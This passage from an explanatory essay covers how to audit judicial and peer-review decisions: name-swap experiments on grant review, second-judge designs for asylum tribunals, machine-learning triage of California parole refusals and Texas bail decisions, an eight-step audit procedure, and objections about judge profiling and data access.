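Compared with the same proposals under white men's names, proposals scored 0.11 points better under white women's names, 0.13 worse under Black men's and 0.15 better under Black women's. None of these differences was statistically significant. Forscher and colleagues had chosen half a point as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and their tests ruled out effects that large. They then analysed the data in 4,536 ways, and 99.7% of the estimates showed no significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

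But half a point is a rather high threshold. In Hoppe and colleagues' data, the racial gap in scores after discussion was 3.2 points on a 10-to-90 scale, or 0.32 points on the 1-to-9 scale. If initial scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, a penalty of about 0.3 points would lower an applicant's chance of discussion from 54% to 46%, enough to account for the whole adjusted racial gap at this stage. The experiment does not rule out a penalty of that size for Black men, because its 95% confidence interval for them runs from 0.13 points better to 0.40 worse. But the estimates for Black men and Black women average out close to zero, so there is no sign that reviewers penalised Black applicants in general.

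The reviewers knew they were in a study and had less work than real NIH reviewers, so they may have been more careful. Hoppe and colleagues also object that the experiment used few proposals, all of them funded, from only four institutes. Half of the proposals were versions that NIH had rejected, so the objection about funding is not quite right. The narrow range of institutes matters more, because the experiment may have missed topics that Black researchers often study.

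### How the regressions and the experiment can both be right

The regressions compare different people with different proposals, over a process that runs from the choice of topic to the award. The experiment compares versions of the same proposal at the first review. It keeps the topic, writing, publication record and university the same, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that works through any of these. Forscher and colleagues also point out that applicants may differ in the mentoring and support they received, and that bias could enter when the panel discusses a proposal.

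Both kinds of study cover the first reviewers' scores, which largely determine which applications the panel discusses. Hoppe and colleagues found the largest racial gap at this selection stage. If reviewers barely respond to the name, most of that gap probably comes from differences between the applications that the regression did not measure. Some proposals may have been weaker. Reviewers may also have undervalued certain methods or career paths more common among Black applicants. Changing only the name cannot separate these explanations, because the methods and career history stay the same.

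### Designs that an asylum tribunal could use

Second decisions on the same file would be especially useful to a tribunal. Research funders routinely collect them, and they can reveal substantial disagreement. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The average correlation between individual reviewers' scores was only 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve and each reviewer supports the half of the proposals they score highest, two reviewers with that correlation would agree on about 58% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. Panels are more consistent, because the average score of three such reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of another three.

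A tribunal could give a random sample of files to a second judge who doesn't know the first result. About 250 files would be enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points. The tribunal would then not have to assume, as Auerbach and Sobel did, how similarly two judges respond to unrecorded evidence. In Canada, the sample would have to include claims that had a hearing, because the tribunal cannot refuse a claim without one.

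A second judge can listen to a recording of a hearing but cannot question the claimant, so some disagreement between the judges might come from the different format. To avoid this, two judges could attend the same hearing and write down their conclusions before discussing the case. The tribunal would also have to decide in advance how to handle claims that the first judge refused but the second would grant. Ignoring the second opinion could send someone back into danger, so these claims should at least get another review.

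A tribunal could not put false information into a live claim, but it could ask judges to decide altered copies of closed files as an exercise. The alteration would have to leave the legal strength of the claim unchanged. Changing the lawyer's name or the city would usually meet this condition. Changing the hearing date would meet it only if the law and the conditions in the home country were the same on both dates. Nationality, religion and often gender would be unsuitable to change, because the danger a claimant faces can depend on them.

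Hiding information has similar limits. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* describes an NIH trial of removing applicants' identities. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* studies an award for young researchers. The funder began hiding applicants' identities at the first stage of review in 2021, and the paper reports less bias towards prestigious institutions after the change, with no sign of gender bias before or after. The lawyer's name could be hidden from a judge who decides on paper, but a judge at a hearing will see the claimant.

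Tribunals could also learn from changes in their own rules, as Witteman and colleagues did from changes at a research funder. If a tribunal plans to make judges record their findings on credibility and danger separately before they decide, it could introduce the requirement in randomly chosen offices first and compare their results with those of the other offices. It could not apply a stricter legal test to some claimants just to compare results, because all claimants are entitled to the same test.

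## How an audit can use an importance ranking

Second decisions and randomised changes of procedure take a lot of staff time, so a tribunal can run only a few of them. An importance ranking takes little work once the records are in a table. It can't show that a tribunal treated anyone unfairly, but it can help an auditor decide which questions to test, which columns to check for errors and which files to read. Some of the clearest examples come from parole and bail decisions in the United States.

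### Parole hearings in California

The California Board of Parole Hearings holds about 6,000 hearings a year to decide whether prisoners who have served enough time are safe to release. The governor's office reviews every decision to release a prisoner but only a small fraction of refusals. A refused prisoner waits between three and fifteen years for the next hearing. The transcripts are public, but most are 100 to 150 pages long, and earlier studies covered about 750 hearings at most.

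Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, propose using machine learning to find parole refusals that deserve a second look. They obtained 35,105 hearing transcripts from 2007 to 2019. Their readers took 40 minutes on average to answer about 100 questions on one transcript, so one person working full time would need nearly twelve years to read them all. In their plan, a program extracts about fifty facts from each transcript, and decision models show which facts tend to go with release. Another tool, which the team had not yet built when they published the plan, would then flag refusals that break the pattern. If the board released 90% of prisoners who had served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and stayed out of trouble for five years, the tool would flag the 10% it refused.

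A flagged refusal may still be right, because the board may have relied on something the program did not extract. Commissioners also deliberate in private, as *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* points out, so the transcript doesn't record everything that mattered. Bell and colleagues therefore want reviewers to occasionally check randomly chosen files too. The tool saves reviewers work if they overturn, say, 12% of flagged refusals and 4% of random ones, but not if the two rates are equal.

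A tool that learns only from overturned refusals could entrench discrimination. If the board refuses Black prisoners more often than others, the refusal of a Black prisoner fits the pattern, so the tool is less likely to flag it. Reviewers then overturn fewer of these refusals, and the tool learns to flag even fewer. To prevent this, Bell and colleagues propose also publishing the overall patterns and looking for unusual refusals within each racial group.

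In *Project Recon*, Hong (2023) carried out the first part of the plan on 34,993 hearings. The regression would rank a randomly chosen release above a randomly chosen refusal about 82% of the time. One useful predictor was the past grant rate of the commissioner who led the hearing. A commissioner at the 10th percentile had released 4.8% of prisoners, and one at the 90th percentile 34.4%. After adjustment for the other features, the odds of release were 2.8 times as high before the more lenient commissioner. This is a ratio of odds, although Hong describes it as 2.8 times the chance. A prisoner with a 10% chance before the strict commissioner would have about a 24% chance before the lenient one.

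Because commissioners work in different prisons and years, Hong also tested this finding by shuffling the hearings 10,000 times among commissioners who had worked in the same prison in the same year. The real grant rates of 14 of the 52 commissioners fell outside the range that the shuffling produced. If commissioners made no difference, there would be at most a 5% chance of finding even one rate outside its range. The test assumes that hearings within a prison and year reach commissioners as if at random, which could be false if, for example, the law changed in the middle of a year. Even so, the test is much better evidence than the regression alone.

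The strongest predictor among the facts of the case was a psychologist's assessment of the prisoner's risk of violence. Ethnicity helped to predict this assessment, so the estimated racial gap depended on how the regression treated it. When the regression included the full assessment, Black prisoners' odds of release were 5% lower than those of similar white prisoners, a gap that could be due to chance. When Hong included only the part of the assessment that the prisoner's other recorded features, including ethnicity, could not predict, the gap grew to 16% and was statistically significant. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the psychologists judge danger equally well in both groups, which the parole data cannot show.

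Laqueur and Copus also propose using models that predict decisions as a screening tool, which they call machine-guided triage. *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication* uses the term "statistical precedent" for models of past decisions that help to assess and improve an adjudication system. In a separate study, Laqueur and Copus compared a parole board's decisions with predicted arrests. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while also removing racial disparities in release. An asylum tribunal could not run this kind of check, and it is imperfect even for parole. Nobody can observe what prisoners who were denied release would have done if released, so the estimate depends on how closely they resemble the people the board did release.

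### Bail decisions that no model could explain

Auditors can also use a model's errors to choose which files to read. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide whether to release someone on a personal bond or require a cash bail payment first. For each magistrate, the study found all the small decision trees that predicted the decisions about equally well. In about 18% of cases, all the trees for that magistrate were wrong.

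The team read 100 of these files. In each one they found an error in the form, a record from another county, or a detail that the data lacked, such as how violent an assault had been. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. Reading such files is a quick way to find faults in the records.

Manchanda and colleagues attribute all the unexplained cases in the sample to noise in the data. But magistrates nearly always know something that the data lack, so readers would probably find missing details in the explained cases too. A magistrate's written reason may also omit the real reason. The team could have mixed in some explained cases, without telling the readers which were which, to check whether errors and missing facts were more common in the unexplained ones.

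The team also removed the unexplained cases before testing its main claim, that most magistrates follow simple rules. Removing a model's errors makes it look more accurate, whatever caused them. If a tree is right in 78 of 100 cases and the team drops 18 of its 22 errors, it is right in 78 of the remaining 82, or 95%. Before the removal, the best trees for the 21 magistrates were 78% accurate on average, while always predicting a refusal of personal bond would have been right in 82.5% of cases. The comparison is rough because the average ignores differences in caseload and the trees may have been trained to give both outcomes equal weight.

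Even so, the models can help an auditor find questions worth testing. Manchanda and colleagues report that the models of two magistrates, Judges 4 and 9, make different predictions in 94% of cases where the defendant is 24 or younger. Since only one magistrate decided each case, an auditor could compare how often the two actually released young defendants with similar charges and records.

Sometimes people first have to work out which features a model uses. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used a neural network to predict from arrest photographs whether judges would jail defendants before trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. To find out what the network was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan created pairs of artificial faces with different predicted chances of jail and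 asked people to describe the difference. People mentioned how well groomed the faces were and, in a later round, how full they were. Other people then rated real photographs for these traits, and their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions. Judges might still be responding to something associated with grooming, such as signs of homelessness, so it would take a further test to show that grooming itself influences them.

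### An audit in eight steps

These projects and the problems described earlier suggest an order for an audit.

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and the legitimate reasons | A standard chosen to fit the result |
| 2. Remove information from after the decision | Features that predict the outcome because they record it |
| 3. Compare accuracy with the base rate | A ranking from a model that learned almost nothing |
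| 4. Add a random column with many values | A high rank that comes only from the number of values |
| 5. Use several importance measures, with intervals | A rank that depends on one measure or one sample |
| 6. Estimate direction and size for every group | A large disadvantage hidden by a low score |
| 7. Test the remaining hypotheses | Differences between the claims as the explanation |
| 8. Have lawyers read the reasons | A legitimate legal reason as the explanation |

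Suppose an auditor has 10,000 asylum decisions from one tribunal over five years. Judges granted 30% of the claims, and the hearing date is the most important feature in a random forest trained to predict the outcomes. The auditor wants to know whether similar claimants had different chances at different times for no good reason. A new law or a change in the danger in claimants' home countries would be a good reason, but pressure to meet a target would not. New judges can lawfully be appointed, but that doesn't justify a different answer to the same claim. Bell and colleagues would also ask judges, claimants, lawyers and others which features to include, and publish a list of those left out, with explanations.

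The auditor then checks what the date column contains. If it records the day the tribunal closed the file, and judges take longer to write refusals, the time between filing and closing partly reveals the outcome. Replacing the closing date with the scheduled hearing date may move the feature to the middle of the ranking, in which case the audit would have found a fault in the records.

The auditor also has to remove findings that judges wrote down with the decision. Bell and colleagues describe a parole commissioner who refused release and said that the prisoner disputed part of the offence. A later commissioner granted release and said that the prisoner didn't dispute it, although the prisoner's account had not changed. Removing such findings leaves fewer legal features in the model, so the auditor can't conclude from their low total importance that law played little part.

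Always predicting refusal would be 70% accurate here. If the forest reaches only 71%, the auditor should set the ranking aside and compare grant rates over time directly. If it reaches 77%, the ranking is worth examining further.

For the fourth step, the auditor adds a shuffled copy of the date column and trains the forest again, repeating this perhaps 100 times. Suppose the real date has an impurity importance of 0.060. If the shuffled copy averages 0.055, nearly all of that score comes from the number of different dates, and the auditor has no reason to suspect the date based on the ranking. If the copy averages 0.020, the auditor continues the audit. The Harris County study would have benefited from this check. Age was among the top 15 features for all 21 magistrates, but that may partly reflect the many values age can take and the team's deliberate overfitting of its models.

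Importance measures can disagree. For one Harris County magistrate, the defendant's homelessness ranked third by permutation importance and 33rd by leave-one-out importance. If the hearing date also ranks high by permutation importance and low by leave-one-out importance, another column, perhaps the judge's name, probably carries much of the same information, and the auditor should examine the two together. The ranking can also depend on the model. Bell and colleagues show two decision trees for the same parole hearings that predict about equally well. One splits first on the psychologist's risk assessment and the other on whether the prisoner had a recent disciplinary record.

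An importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the chance of a grant, so the auditor now looks at grant rates. Suppose judges granted 38% of claims in the first half of the period and 22% in the second. If the rate for each nationality stayed the same, the mix of claimants changed, and judges probably decided claims much as before. If the rates fell within nationalities too, the date may still have affected the outcomes.

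The auditor should also compare outcomes for small groups, regardless of where group membership falls in the importance ranking. In a group of 50 claimants with a true grant rate of 30%, chance alone can move the recorded rate by about 13 points either way. The auditor should report that margin and should not describe the lack of a significant gap as equal treatment.

If the tribunal assigns hearing dates at random among claims filed in the same week, the simplest test is to compare earlier and later hearings. Otherwise, the auditor could draw 250 files from each half of the period, hide the dates and results as far as possible, and ask a new group of judges to decide them all under the same legal rules. If these judges grant about 37% of the early files and 23% of the late ones, the later claims were probably weaker. If they grant similar shares of both, the claims were probably comparable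 and the tribunal's standard changed. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, small enough to tell that gap from none. The test could miss a change in how convincing claimants were in person.

Finally, lawyers read the reasons in a mixture of early and late files. If the standard changed, they might find any of the following:

- A higher court narrowed the legal test halfway through the period, and the later refusals apply the new test correctly. The date mattered, and the change was lawful.
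- The law stayed the same, but later refusals fault claimants for lacking documents that the law does not require. The tribunal made legal errors, and someone should review those refusals.
- The reasons look sound in both halves. Similar claims received different answers, and the auditor still doesn't know why.

The last result does not prove that the tribunal was fair, because written reasons can conceal a motive. The auditor would next ask about workloads, instructions to judges and new appointments.

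### Objections to auditing judges by model

An audit does not always need a predictive model. Many of the most informative results about asylum came from tables of grant rates or comparisons within one court, which do not require a random forest. When an auditor already knows which feature to examine, a direct comparison is usually better. A model is more useful when there are dozens of features or when the auditor does not know which files to review first.

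A more serious concern is that people will use the results to pick judges. Lawyers may try to steer cases towards lenient judges, but a government has more power to steer them towards strict ones, and lawyers for Somali claimants in the United States say the government there has done so. France's ban on profiling named judges limits what outsiders can publish, but a government can still study its own records. Random assignment that officials cannot override is a better protection, because knowing a judge's record is of little use to anyone who can't choose the judge. Manchanda et al. and Hong also hid the names of the people they studied. This lets the public see how much decisions vary, although an agency could probably match the results to its own files.

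Audits can also pressure judges to decide as their colleagues do, or as the government wants. Auerbach and Sobel treat a judge's departure from colleagues' behaviour as a reason for closer scrutiny, which may reveal outstanding work as well as poor work. Flagging individual decisions for review, as Bell and colleagues propose, puts less pressure on judges than ranking judges by grant rate. Such safeguards depend on the reviewing body being independent of the government. Where a government already takes credit for replacing judges it considers too generous, an audit that names judges could easily do more harm than good.

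Institutions may also refuse to hand over the data. California's prison department withheld prisoners' race from Bell and colleagues, who negotiated for about nine months and then went to court. The court ruled that the data were public records. An official also asked the team to drop a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity and suggested the parole board's chief lawyer as a replacement, but the team declined. In their article on machine-guided triage, by contrast, Laqueur and Copus thank two people at the same board for their openness. A board that can choose its researchers can favour those it expects to be less critical, even if the researchers it admits do honest work.

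Bell and colleagues recommend stronger public-records laws, independent state commissions that collect the data, and reporting publicly when an agency refuses to release it. Their lawsuit might well have failed in Georgia, where the law classifies the parole board's files as confidential state secrets. A leak of asylum records could also expose claimants or their families to the people they fled. A tribunal can address that risk by giving vetted researchers access on secure computers, and it doesn't need control over which findings they publish.
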